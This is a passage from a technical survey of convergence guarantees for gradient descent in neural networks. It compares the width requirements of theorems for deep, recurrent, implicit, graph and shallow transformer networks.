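Even the n⁸ bound requires impractically large networks. In *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021) calculated that a 1,001-layer network trained on ImageNet would need about 10¹⁷² weights under this bound. The largest known network at the time had about 10¹¹.

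### One wide layer at the bottom

Practical networks are often widest near the input and narrow towards the output. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) proved convergence for this shape in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*. Their theorem requires at least n neurons in the first hidden layer and widths that never increase from the second hidden layer on. The layers after the first can have constant width, however large n is. The infinite-width kernel of the previous section does not apply to such a network.

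The proof uses the gradient with respect to the second layer of weights, W₂. This gradient is a product of two factors: the n by m₁ matrix F₁ of first-layer outputs, and the errors carried back from the output through the upper layers. If F₁ has n independent rows, the contributions of different examples cannot cancel. An error also cannot vanish on its way back. Each step leads from a narrower layer to one at least as wide, so a full-rank weight matrix never maps a non-zero vector to zero. Nguyen and Mondelli assume that the slope of the activation lies between some γ > 0 and 1, so the activations cannot block the error either. Together these facts give

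‖∇Φ‖² ≥ γ^(2(L−1)) · σ_min(F₁)² · Πₕ σ_min(Wₕ)² · ‖e‖²,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value and the product runs over the weight matrices above W₂.

The slope condition excludes the ReLU, tanh and softplus. It allows smoothed versions of the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. With γ = 0.1 and ten hidden layers, the first factor is 10⁻¹⁸, so the guaranteed rate is tiny unless the weights compensate.

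A first layer of width exactly n is enough for some initializations. Nguyen and Mondelli start W₂ at or near zero, so the initial output is almost zero, and make the weights in later layers large. A small change in W₂ then changes the output a lot, so the network can fit the labels before F₁ changes much.

LeCun's initialization, a common default, gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer. For this choice the width condition becomes

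m₁ ≳ 2^O(L) · n²/λ*²,

where λ* is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix of inner products between first-layer outputs. Each later layer must also be about 2 per cent narrower than the one below it. Nguyen and Mondelli prove that λ* stays above a constant for random sub-Gaussian inputs on a sphere, a class that includes uniformly distributed points, as long as n is at most a fixed power of d.

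### A short proof for deep ReLU networks

Quynh Nguyen's *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) puts the wide layer at the top of the network and proves convergence for the ReLU without counting sign changes. The proof is short enough to give in full, here for a network with a single output.

Let F be the n by m_L matrix whose rows are the last hidden layer's outputs on the training inputs, and v the vector of output weights. The predictions are Fv, the errors are e = y − Fv, and gradient descent trains every layer. The network uses the standard parameterisation. The kernel matrix is

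H = FFᵀ + (terms from the hidden layers),

and, as before, the other terms cannot lower its smallest eigenvalue, which is therefore at least σ_min(F)². This bound is useful because F does not involve σ′. A neuron that switches on or off changes σ′ abruptly but changes F only gradually.

The theorem needs m_L ≥ n, since F cannot have n independent rows otherwise. It also needs some notation:

- α is the smallest singular value of F at the start.
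- Cₕ is the distance that the weights Wₕ may move, and Λₕ is the initial spectral norm of Wₕ plus Cₕ. For the output weights, write C_v and Λ_v.
- Gₕ is ‖X‖_F, the Frobenius norm of the matrix of inputs, times the product of the Λ's of all layers except h.
- S is the sum of (Gₕ/Λ_v)² over the hidden layers.

The ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. So as long as the norm of each weight matrix stays within its bound Λ, the gradient of the loss with respect to layer h has norm at most Gₕ‖e‖, and changing each hidden matrix by ΔWₕ changes F by at most Σₕ (Gₕ/Λ_v)‖ΔWₕ‖.

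The initial weights must satisfy three conditions.

| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| 16Gₕ‖e(0)‖ ≤ Cₕα², for every layer including the output | No layer moves further than allowed |
| 32Λ_vS‖e(0)‖ ≤ α³ | The rows of F stay independent |
| 16Λ_v²S ≤ α² | Changes in F do not undo the progress of the output weights |

If these conditions hold and the step size η is small enough, the loss after k steps is at most (1 − ηα²/8)ᵏ times its initial value. The proof is by induction on k, assuming that up to step k the weights stay within their bounds, σ_min(F) is at least α/2, and the loss has decayed at the stated rate.

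1. **The weights stay close.** Layer h moves by at most ηGₕ‖e(s)‖ at step s. The errors decay geometrically, so these movements add up to at most 16Gₕ‖e(0)‖/α². By the condition on layer h, this is at most Cₕ.
2. **The rows of F stay independent.** By the bound on changes in F, F has moved by at most Σₕ (Gₕ/Λ_v)·16Gₕ‖e(0)‖/α² = 16Λ_vS‖e(0)‖/α². The condition on α³ makes this at most α/2, so σ_min(F) is still at least α/2.
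3. **The loss falls.** One step changes the output weights by ηFᵀe. Insert the product F(k)v(k+1), which combines the old features with the new output weights, between the old and new predictions. This gives

e(k+1) = (I − ηF(k)F(k)ᵀ) e(k) − (F(k+1) − F(k)) v(k+1).

The first term has length at most (1 − ηα²/4)‖e(k)‖. The second has length at most ηΛ_v²S‖e(k)‖, which is at most (ηα²/16)‖e(k)‖ by the last condition. The length of the error is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − 3ηα²/16 at each step, so the loss falls by more than the theorem claims, which completes the induction.

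The proof needs no bound on second derivatives and no semi-smoothness, but it relies on a restrictive last condition. The hidden layers' part of the kernel matrix has no eigenvalue above Λ_v²S, which this condition limits to one sixteenth of the smallest eigenvalue of FFᵀ at the start. Training in this regime is close to linear regression on the random features F, a convex problem. The theorem shows that training the hidden layers at the same time does not prevent convergence, but not that it helps.

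### Which widths satisfy the conditions

With a suitable initialization, m_L = n is enough. This initialization sets the output weights to zero, chooses hidden weights for which F has full rank, and multiplies all the hidden weights by a factor β. The ReLU is homogeneous, so α² grows like β^(2L). The lower bound on α² grows only like β^L in the condition on movement and like β^(2L−2) in the last condition. The condition on α³ has an even larger margin. A large enough β therefore satisfies all three conditions, and the other layers can have any constant width.

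For one hidden layer and LeCun's initialization, the conditions hold once the width is of order n²/λ*², if d ≤ n. Nguyen states that λ* is bounded below when d ≥ nʳ for some r ≥ 2, but the theorem by Nguyen and Mondelli used to support this requires only n ≤ dʳ.

The same initialization fails in the deep case, and widening the last layer does not help. When the last hidden layer has m_L neurons and the others have m′, its weight matrix has a norm of about √(m_L/m′). The factor S then grows in proportion to m_L, and so does α². To break the tie, Nguyen draws the output weights with a variance of m_L^(−4/3) instead of 1/m_L, which makes Λ_v² of order m_L^(−1/3). The last condition becomes m_L^(1/3) ≳ n·max(m′, d), or

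m_L ≳ n³ · max(m′, d)³,

up to logarithms and with the depth treated as a constant.

Later papers quote this result as cubic width, but the second factor can be as large as the first. For n = 1,000 MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each, and other layers no wider than 784, n³ is 10⁹ but the full expression is about 5·10¹⁷. The second factor is modest only if d and m′ grow like a small power of n, and both must exceed some such power for the failure probability in Nguyen's corollary to be small. The inputs must also be drawn independently from a distribution under which Lipschitz functions concentrate around their means, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere.

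### The smallest eigenvalue as the bottleneck

Most of the quantities in these conditions are easy to estimate. Random matrix theory gives the norms of the weights, and the initial error is of order √n for labels of constant size. The difficult quantity is α, or more generally the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. It depends on the data, and when it is small it can cancel the improvement from a lower power of n.

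For n evenly spaced inputs on half a circle, λ* falls like 1/n³ because neighbouring inputs produce nearly identical ReLU outputs. The required width n²/λ*² then grows like n⁸.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that, for deep ReLU networks with random inputs rescaled to length one, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix lies between a constant and a constant times L. The proof of the lower bound uses the matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)ʳ for an even r. Its diagonal entries are 1. Two random inputs have an inner product of about 1/√d, so the other entries in a row add up to about n/d^(r/2). If this sum is small, the diagonal dominates and no eigenvalue is close to zero.

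The choice of r limits how many examples the eigenvalue bound can handle. A larger r weakens the bound because it contains the square of the r-th coefficient in the ReLU's Hermite polynomial expansion, which is about 0.08 for r = 2 and 0.0005 for r = 10.

Nguyen and colleagues bound the finite-width kernel matrix directly, for which one layer with about n neurons, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. That layer can be anywhere in the network, and the others can be much narrower, even bottlenecks. Showing that the kernel is close to its infinite-width limit would instead need order n⁴ neurons in every layer, with the convergence rate they cite. A corrected version of the paper in 2022 repaired two lemmas and left the main theorems unchanged.

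*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) dropped the assumption of random inputs. Its bounds for ReLU networks hold for any points on a sphere, including when d stays fixed while n grows, and depend on δ, a measure of how close to collinear the inputs are. For one hidden layer, the bound is of order δ²/d³, according to the survey *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the bound δ/n² that Zou and Gu proved for two-layer networks, it does not contain n. But in a fixed dimension δ must shrink as n grows, because only a limited number of points can lie on a sphere at least a given distance apart.

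### Fewer neurons than examples

Every proof that relies on a matrix of layer outputs needs at least n neurons in some layer, because a matrix with fewer columns than rows has dependent rows. The rank of the kernel matrix can instead be as large as the number of weights, and two adjacent layers of √n neurons have n weights between them. Fitting n arbitrary labels generally takes at least n weights.

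In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022), Bombari, Amani and Mondelli showed that the kernel is well conditioned at almost this size. Their proof uses the part of the kernel that comes from the weights between the last two hidden layers. For one example, the gradient with respect to these weights contains every product of an output of the lower layer with a backpropagated signal in the upper layer, so it has length m_{L−1}m_L. The gradients for n examples can therefore be linearly independent once m_{L−1}m_L exceeds n. The proof subtracts the averages from both factors and from their products, then applies a bound on the singular values of matrices with independent rows.

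The theorem requires n·log⁸n to be much smaller than m_{L−1}m_L. For n = 1,000, log⁸n is about 5 million, so two equal layers would need more than 70,000 neurons each. Researchers usually summarise the requirement as √n neurons per layer, which omits the logarithmic factor and gives only 32. The activation must be smooth and the inputs random. Each layer's width can be at most a constant times that of the layer below it, starting from the input, so the input dimension d must also be at least of order √n.

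Bombari and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on the squared loss converges at a linear rate for such networks, with a modified initialization. They make the initial output zero by pairing neurons in the last hidden layer, as Zhu does for one hidden layer, and they multiply the variance of the output weights by d³n². For n = 1,000 and d = 100, this makes the output weights a million times larger than usual. As in the other special initializations, the large scale means that the weights need to move very little, so the network can be narrower. In an experiment that the theorem does not cover, four-layer ReLU networks with an ordinary initialization, trained with Adam on random data, also began to reach zero loss at widths of order √n.

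Another approach keeps the activation patterns fixed during training. Noy and colleagues use a separate, untrained random network to decide which neurons are active on each input, and prove convergence at a width of order n²L when the depth is at least of order log n. One can then convert the trained network into an ordinary ReLU network with the same outputs on all training examples by solving a linear system for each layer. This gives a way to find a ReLU network with zero loss, but the theorem does not show that gradient descent on a ReLU network of that width would find one.

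### Classification with a margin

A classifier only needs outputs with the right signs, which is a weaker requirement than matching n target values. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) uses this fact to analyze ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that the features of the limiting tangent kernel separate the two classes with a positive margin. A width polynomial in log n, log(1/ε) and the logarithm of the inverse failure probability is then enough to reach a test error of ε, and gradient descent needs about 1/ε steps and 1/ε² examples.

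For the proof, it is enough that one direction in weight space improves the output on every example at once, so the kernel matrix does not have to be well-conditioned. The margin measures how good the best such direction is, while the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix measures the worst case over all possible labels.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) points out that Ji and Telgarsky's argument uses the fact that doubling the hidden weights of a two-layer ReLU network doubles its output, which is not true of deep networks. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless extended the result to deep networks, with a width polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε.

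These widths are small only if the margin does not shrink with n. If the kernel matrix has smallest eigenvalue λ₀, some function in the kernel's space with norm at most √(n/λ₀) fits any labels of ±1, so the margin is at least √(λ₀/n). Random labels can bring the margin close to this lower bound, and the required width is then polynomial in n again. The required width also depends on ε, so no fixed width guarantees convergence to zero loss. In general, the best known rates for test error have not yet been proved at such small widths. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) obtains the optimal rate for deep ReLU networks at a width polynomial in L, n and d.

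### Fixed width when the input dimension is large

Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, removed the condition on width altogether, at the price of a strong condition on the data. The starting point is a PL inequality in a ball, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, with an explicit condition on the radius. It applies to any smooth function f that is never negative. Let μ be the smallest value of ‖∇f‖²/f in a ball of radius r around the initial point w₀. If

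4f(w₀) < r²μ,

then gradient flow, and gradient descent with a small enough step, converge at a linear rate to a point in the ball where f is zero. The path argument above explains the condition: the flow travels at most 2√(f(w₀)/μ), which is less than r, so it never leaves the region where the inequality holds.

To apply this to a network, Chatterjee uses the part of the kernel that comes from the first layer's weights. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights of neuron r in that layer is x times a number q_r(x), which is a sum, over paths from the neuron to the output, of products of weights and activation slopes. If the inputs are linearly independent, this part of the kernel has a positive smallest eigenvalue unless all the q_r vanish on some input. To rule this out, Chatterjee starts with zero weights in the first layer, positive weights in the other hidden layers and large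 positive output weights. With strictly increasing activations, such as tanh, every term in the sum is then positive, so no q_r vanishes.

Chatterjee's theorem allows any fixed depth and any fixed widths, even a single neuron per layer. But it assumes that the n inputs are linearly independent, which requires the input dimension d to be at least n, and a linear model can then fit all the labels. Chatterjee states that the result does not cover the common case of far more examples than input dimensions.

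With random Gaussian weights, convergence is guaranteed only if all weights above the first layer happen to be large and positive, which has positive probability. In a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, 30 weights must each lie more than four standard deviations above zero, and the guaranteed probability is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The true probability of convergence may be much higher. In Chatterjee's experiments with networks of this size, the error decreased steadily and exponentially from the positive initialization but did not consistently reach zero from ordinary Gaussian initializations.

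Nearly uncorrelated inputs allow a small width without a special sign pattern. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* that order log n neurons are enough for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network to converge globally under gradient flow on n examples. The inputs must be high-dimensional and have low correlations, and the loss then decays exponentially at a rate of order 1/n. A ReLU network can learn from an example only if some neuron is active on it, and order log n random neurons are likely to include an active one for every example.

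### Training with noise

In October 2026, Tsipory and colleagues published a convergence theorem for deep networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. It covers continuous-time Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with added Gaussian noise, together with a penalty on large weights, but not plain gradient descent. In the standard parameterisation, the theorem requires, up to logarithms, width of order n² for networks with one hidden layer and of order n³ in every hidden layer of deeper networks of constant depth.

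The proof relies on noise instead of arguing that the weights stay close to their initial values. Tsipory and colleagues match the penalty to the initial distribution of the weights and use a version of the second law of thermodynamics to limit how far the distribution can ever drift from the initial one. An event with initial probability p therefore has probability at most about p^(1/β) at any later time, where 1/β is the noise level.

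At initialization, the kernel matrix is badly conditioned with probability of about exp(−m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Bad conditioning stays unlikely during training if m is well above βn. But the noise leaves an expected loss of order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks, so β must be of order n or n², respectively, to make this loss small. Multiplying these values of β by n gives the two widths. For one hidden layer, the loss also provably converges to zero if the noise stops after a suitable time and gradient flow takes over.

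Tsipory and colleagues acknowledge that these widths are not smaller than those for noiseless training. They compare their n³ with the n² of Nguyen and Mondelli, who require only one layer to be wide.

### The widths compared

The table omits constants and logarithms. "Special" means an initialization chosen to satisfy the conditions of the theorem, and m′ is the width of the other hidden layers.

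| Result | Width | Activation | Layers that must be wide | Trained layers | Data assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Lee and colleagues | 2^O(L)n⁴/λ₀⁴ | Smooth | All | All | No two inputs parallel |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | n²⁴L¹²k/δ⁸ | ReLU | All | All but first and output | Separation δ |
| Zou and Gu | n⁸L¹²k/δ⁴ | ReLU | All | All but output | Separation δ |
| Huang and Yau | n³/λ³ | Smooth | All | All | Small groups of inputs independent |
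| Nguyen and Mondelli, special | n | Smooth, slope at least γ | First | All | Independent first-layer outputs |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, LeCun | 2^O(L)n²/λ*² | Smooth, slope at least γ | First | All | Inputs on a sphere, λ* > 0 |
| Nguyen, special | n | ReLU | Last hidden | All | Independent last-layer outputs |
| Nguyen, small output weights | n³·max(m′, d)³ | ReLU | Last hidden | All | Random, concentrated |
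| Noy and colleagues | n²L | ReLU with fixed patterns | All | All but first and output | Bounded inner products |
| Bombari and colleagues, special | √n | Smooth | Last two hidden | All | Random, concentrated |
| Chen and colleagues, classification | Polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε | ReLU | All | All | Margin |
| Chatterjee, special | Any fixed width | Smooth, increasing | None | All | Independent inputs, so d ≥ n |
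| Tsipory and colleagues, with noise | n³ | Smooth, bounded | All | All | λ* > 0 |

For n = 1,000, n²⁴ is 10⁷², n⁸ is 10²⁴, n⁴ is 10¹², n³ is 10⁹ and n² is 10⁶. These numbers do not rank the theorems, because the settings differ. Zou and Gu's 10²⁴ holds for any separated inputs and a standard initialization, with the output weights fixed so that the hidden layers must fit the data. The special cases that need only 1,000 neurons depend on weights scaled to suit the proof, and in Nguyen's theorem the output weights do nearly all the fitting. These figures also omit factors that can be larger than the powers of n. With ten hidden layers and δ = 0.1, the factor L¹²/δ⁴ multiplies Zou and Gu's width by 10¹⁶.

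## Recurrent, implicit, graph and attention networks, 2018 to 2026

The proofs for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks rely on every layer having its own random weights, the number of layers being finite, and each neuron applying a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Recurrent networks reuse one weight matrix, implicit networks act as if they had infinitely many layers, and attention computes weighted sums whose weights depend on the input. Each change breaks at least one of the four ingredients of the two-layer proof: a positive definite limit kernel matrix, an initial kernel matrix close to that limit, a kernel that changes little when the weights move little, and an argument that small weight movement keeps the loss decaying fast while fast decay keeps the movement small.

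### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence of input vectors, called tokens, one at a time. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *On the Convergence Rate of Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved convergence for the classical version with ReLU activations. Their proof appeared in October 2018, a month before the theorems for deep fully connected networks. The network keeps a hidden state h of m neurons and updates it at each of L time steps:

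hₜ = σ(Whₜ₋₁ + Axₜ), starting from h₀ = 0, with output Bhₜ at step t.

The sequence length L acts as the depth. Gradient descent trains only W, while A and B keep their random Gaussian values. The loss sums the squared errors of the k outputs at every step except the first, because the outputs there do not depend on W.

All tokens have length at most one. The first token has length exactly one and a last coordinate of 1/√2, and the first tokens of any two training sequences are at least δ apart. Some such condition is necessary because two sequences that share their first ten tokens get the same outputs for those ten steps, so no weights can fit different labels there.

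If the width is at least some polynomial in n, k, L, 1/δ and log(1/ε), gradient descent and SGD both bring the loss below ε. The number of steps is a polynomial in n, k and L, times log(1/ε)/δ², up to logarithmic factors. The paper does not give the exponents of these polynomials. The same group later removed the width's dependence on ε for fully connected networks.

The new difficulty is in analyzing the random start (ingredient 2). In a fully connected network, each layer's weights are independent of the layer's input, so the neurons receive independent Gaussian numbers. In the recurrent network, h₂ depends on W, so the entries of Wh₂ are not Gaussian once h₂ is known.

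The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian matrix acts independently on orthogonal directions. Allen-Zhu and colleagues split the current hidden state into a part inside the subspace spanned by all n sequences' earlier hidden states, which has at most nL dimensions, and a part orthogonal to it. On the orthogonal part, W acts like a newly drawn matrix. The earlier states already depend on how W acts within the subspace, so the proof bounds the worst case there. When m is much larger than nL, W stretches no vector in the subspace by much more than √2, and the ReLU removes about half of the squared length. Without the restriction to a small subspace, the worst-case factor would be about 2.8, which compounds to 10⁴⁵ over 100 steps.

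With this decomposition, the length of each hidden state stays between ½ and order L. The new part of each state has length at least of order 1/L², up to logarithmic factors, and the new parts for different sequences stay about δ/2 apart.

Ingredient 3 is also harder, because a change in W affects every time step at once. Leaving out factors polynomial in n, L, k and 1/δ, training moves W by order 1/√m in spectral norm and switches at most order m^(2/3) neurons at each time step. The switched neurons contribute a vector with few non-zero entries. Later time steps shrink this vector by a factor of about m^(−1/6), apart from a remainder with entries too small to switch many neurons. If the network is wide enough, m^(−1/6) cancels the polynomial factors in the bounds, so the errors do not compound. Cancelling a factor of 1,000 takes 10¹⁸ neurons.

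To bound the gradient from below, the proof makes a small random change to one neuron's weights that flips whether the neuron is active on a single example, as in the proof for fully connected networks. Here the change must affect only one sequence at one step. The proof therefore moves the weights along the part of that sequence's state that is orthogonal to all earlier states, so nothing changes at earlier steps. To avoid flips at later steps and on other sequences, it uses only neurons whose inputs there are too far from zero to change sign.

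In 2024, Cayci and Eryilmaz studied recurrent networks in which each neuron feeds back only into itself. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, report that a width logarithmic in n is enough for those networks. But beyond a cutoff that depends on the activation, the required width and number of gradient descent steps can both grow exponentially with the sequence length. The same number multiplies a neuron's state at every time step, and a factor of 1.1 becomes about 13,800 after 100 time steps. The full random matrix in the 2018 theorem mixes the neurons, which keeps typical products of this kind near one.

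### Implicit networks and neural ODEs

An implicit network defines its hidden vector z as the solution of an equation. Gao and Gao (2022), in *Gradient Descent Optimizes Infinite-Depth ReLU Implicit Networks with Linear Widths*, study

z = σ(γAz + σ(Wx)), with output f(x) = b·z,

where σ is the ReLU and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from zero, amounts to running a network with infinitely many layers that share the matrix A.

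The equation may have no solution or several, a new difficulty that must be resolved before any of the four ingredients can be used. For example, with a single neuron, γA = 2 and σ(Wx) = 1, it becomes z = max(2z + 1, 0), which no number satisfies. If γ‖A‖ is below one, applying the right-hand side to any two vectors brings them closer together, since the ReLU never increases distances. The equation then has exactly one solution, and the repeated layers converge to it. Under the same condition, the implicit function theorem gives the gradient without storing any intermediate layers.

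However, training changes A, and researchers have observed that implicit networks need more and more iterations to find the solution as training goes on. Gao and Gao choose γ in advance so that γ₀ = γ(‖A(0)‖ + C) is below one for some constant C. They then use the argument of ingredient 4 to prove that A stays within C of its initial value. This bound keeps the solution unique throughout training, as well as keeping the kernel well-behaved.

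The rest of the proof follows Nguyen's short argument for deep ReLU networks. The n by m matrix Z of solutions on the training inputs replaces the matrix of last-layer outputs, and α is the smallest singular value of Z at initialization. If α is large enough compared with the initial error and the norms of the weights, the loss after k steps is at most (1 − ηα²/4)ᵏ times its initial value. Infinite depth affects the conditions only through powers of 1/(1 − γ₀), because each layer contributes at most γ₀ times as much as the one before.

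A width proportional to n is enough for specially chosen initial weights, and a width of order n² is enough for common random ones. The special choice sets b to zero and makes the entries of A non-negative, which gives an explicit formula for Z. In one of Gao and Gao's examples, A is a multiple of the identity. Each neuron then feeds back only into itself and z is a rescaled copy of σ(Wx), so the network starts out as an ordinary two-layer network. As in Nguyen's theorem, the conditions also ensure that the network fits the data mainly through its output weights.

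Gao and co-authors had already proved convergence in 2021 at a width of order n², by showing that the kernel matrix stays positive definite. According to Gao and Gao, that proof used the same scaling factor γ but needed an extra skip connection to the output, which limited the networks it covered.

A neural ODE is the limit of a residual network with a residual scale of order 1/L, and its hidden vector follows a differential equation. The 2025 paper *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* identifies two properties of the activation that matter for training. Smoothness guarantees unique solutions to the forward equation that computes the output and the backward equation that computes the gradient. Non-linearity keeps the tangent kernel positive definite. With a linear activation, the network would be a linear function of its input, and the kernel matrix would be singular whenever n exceeds d.

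### Graph networks and normalisation layers

A graph network takes a graph as its input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer adds every node's vector to those of its neighbours and passes the sum through a fully connected layer. The network computes its output from the sum of all node vectors. In 2019, Du, Hou and co-authors derived the tangent kernel of these networks at infinite width, for any fixed depth. They used a recursion similar to the one for convolutional networks, with a node's neighbours in place of an image patch.

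This kernel can be used for kernel regression on graphs, and Du, Hou and co-authors also bounded the number of examples needed to learn certain simple functions of a graph. They did not prove that a graph network of finite width trains to zero loss. Such a proof would have to bound the kernel's movement (ingredients 3 and 4) and show that λ₀ is positive (ingredient 1), but λ₀ can be zero even when the graphs are all different. Suppose one graph is a ring of six nodes, the other is two separate triangles, and every node has the same features. Every node has two neighbours, so whatever the weights, all twelve nodes have the same vector within each layer. The network therefore gives both graphs the same output, and if their labels are 0 and 1, the squared loss cannot fall below ¼.

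Normalisation layers rescale a network's signals or weights during training. In 2020, Dukler, Gu and Montúfar proved global convergence for two-layer ReLU networks with weight normalisation, which writes each weight vector as a length times a direction, w = g·v/‖v‖, and trains g and v separately. They showed that convergence is linear when the width is polynomial in n.

Suppose each coordinate of v starts with standard deviation α, and g starts at ‖v‖/α, so that w is a standard Gaussian vector. For each neuron that is active on two inputs, the unnormalised kernel contains the inner product of the inputs. Weight normalisation splits this inner product into a part along v, which comes from training g, and a part perpendicular to v, which comes from training the direction and is multiplied by 1/α². For α = 1, the two parts add up to the original kernel. Ingredient 3 also needs a lower bound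 on ‖v‖, because the gradient is divided by ‖v‖. The initial length of v is such a bound, since the gradient with respect to v is perpendicular to v and a perpendicular step can only make v longer.

### Attention: the shallow transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process all tokens of a sequence together. Self-attention replaces each token xᵢ by a weighted average of transformed tokens:

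Σⱼ pᵢⱼW_V xⱼ, with pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β·(W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ)).

The softmax normalises the weights pᵢⱼ so that their sum over j is one. The query, key and value weight matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each have m rows.

Earlier proofs treat an activation as a function of one number, whereas each output of the softmax depends on all T tokens. A second problem is the choice of the scale β, which multiplies the inner products in the exponent. With unit-variance weights, these inner products have size about √m, where m is the width. The original transformer uses β = 1/√m, which keeps the exponent of order one, so the attention weights of a single head stay random at any width. With β = 1/m, the scale that suits kernel arguments, the exponent tends to zero as m grows and attention reduces to plain averaging. For m = 10,000, the exponents of two tokens typically differ by 0.01, which gives the tokens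 weights of 0.5025 and 0.4975.

*On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (Wu, Chrysos and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence at both scales. The network has one single-head attention layer, a ReLU, an average over the tokens and a linear output. It has no skip connections or layer normalisation, and the usual weight matrix between attention and ReLU is fixed as the identity. Gradient descent trains the query, key, value and output weights on the squared loss.

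| Initial weights | Softmax scale β | Sufficient width, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun or He | 1/√m | n³ |
| LeCun or He | 1/m | n² |
| NTK | 1/m | n |

The abstract mentions only the quadratic width. Arda and colleagues attribute that width to the scale 1/√m, but the theorem requires a width of n³ at that scale.

The proof again follows Nguyen's argument, with F as the n by m matrix of last-layer outputs, so the theorem shows only that training the attention weights does no harm.

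Wu and colleagues make two assumptions about the data to show that F is well-conditioned at initialization. The T tokens of each example must be linearly independent, which requires T ≤ d. If the smallest eigenvalue of the tokens' matrix of inner products is c, any weighted average the softmax produces then has squared length at least c/T, so attention cannot average the tokens to zero. Different examples must also be dissimilar, so that the diagonal of FFᵀ dominates the other entries.

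Under the dissimilarity assumption, for two examples X and X′, written as matrices with one token per row, the probability that the inner product of XᵀX and X′ᵀX′ exceeds t is at most exp(−t^c′), for some constant c′ > 0. Wu and colleagues found that similarities among 100 sentences from a dataset of film reviews decay rapidly. But the theorem's probability of failure, as printed, includes a term exp(−C(n − 1)^(−c′)/T), for an unspecified constant C. This term approaches one as n or T grows, so the theorem guarantees little for large datasets unless C is very large.

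At the scale 1/m, Wu and colleagues also computed the limiting kernel, which is that of a two-layer ReLU network applied to the average token. Examples with the same average therefore become indistinguishable. If the network receives each list of 100 numbers as 100 one-dimensional tokens, the average is a single number, and a ReLU network without biases can fit at most two independent labels, one for positive and one for negative averages. Training failed in the experiment with this setup but succeeded when each list formed a single token of dimension 100.

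On MNIST, a one-layer vision transformer trained about equally well with the scales β = 1/m and β = 1/√m at width 16, but at width 16,384 training with β = 1/m was extremely slow. With β = 1/√m, the attention weights changed a lot during training. When the theorem's network was trained on synthetic data, its kernel also changed quickly at first and settled later, so early training was outside the kernel regime.

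### When attention loses the gradient

*Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (2024) shows that the PL inequality can fail when gradient descent trains only the query weights. Softmax attention can then stop at a point with zero gradient and positive loss. The counterexample uses a single training example with two tokens. Under the same conditions, Gaussian attention, which weights tokens by the distance between query and key vectors, reaches a global minimum.

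A formula from Arda and colleagues shows one general way the gradient can vanish. The gradient with respect to the attention weights contains the covariance matrix of the tokens under the softmax weights, and this covariance shrinks as the weights concentrate on one token. For two tokens, it is ¼ of the squared distance between them when the weights are ½ and ½, and 250 times smaller when the weights are 0.999 and 0.001.

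Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, studied the extreme case in which the softmax averages all tokens equally. Every token then leaves the attention layer with the same vector, so the output matrix has rank one and the guaranteed convergence rate drops to zero. A skip connection adds the original tokens back. With tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the value matrix W_V equal to the identity, averaging alone gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, and the skip connection raises them to 2 and 1. This prevents a singular matrix for almost every W_V, although W_V = −I would make it singular again.

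Qin and colleagues prove a linear convergence rate for one layer with a single attention head, a feedforward network and skip connections, but no layer normalisation. They assume that the initial weight matrices have full rank and satisfy a further condition on their scale, which they leave to other work. Their explicit rate for Gaussian weights also assumes at least 4d outputs per token. The network computes these outputs from d numbers per token through one shared matrix, so it can fit only labels that span at most d dimensions. With that many outputs, it therefore cannot reach zero loss for general labels.

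### Many heads and logarithmic width

Arda and colleagues removed the requirement of a positive definite kernel. Their transformer has m attention heads, each with its own attention matrix and one neuron with a smooth, bounded activation. The output is the sum of the heads scaled by 1/√m. Each head's attention stays random as m grows, but the kernel averages over independent heads, so it has a deterministic limit, which includes a contribution from the attention weights.

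They replace ingredient 1 with an assumption about the labels, which must come from a function in the limiting kernel's function class with a fixed bound on its size. The algorithm replaces ingredient 4, because after every step it projects each head back to within order 1/√m of its starting weights. With D = d + log m and the failure probabilities omitted, the mean squared error of the averaged weights after k steps is at most of order

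D²/√k + √(D log n/m) + √(D³/m).

For a fixed target error, the number of heads needs to grow only logarithmically with n. But the error bound decreases at order 1/√k instead of exponentially, and for any fixed m it never reaches zero. The logarithmic width also does not extend to arbitrary labels, because fitting random labels can require a function whose size grows with n, and the constants in the bound grow with that size.

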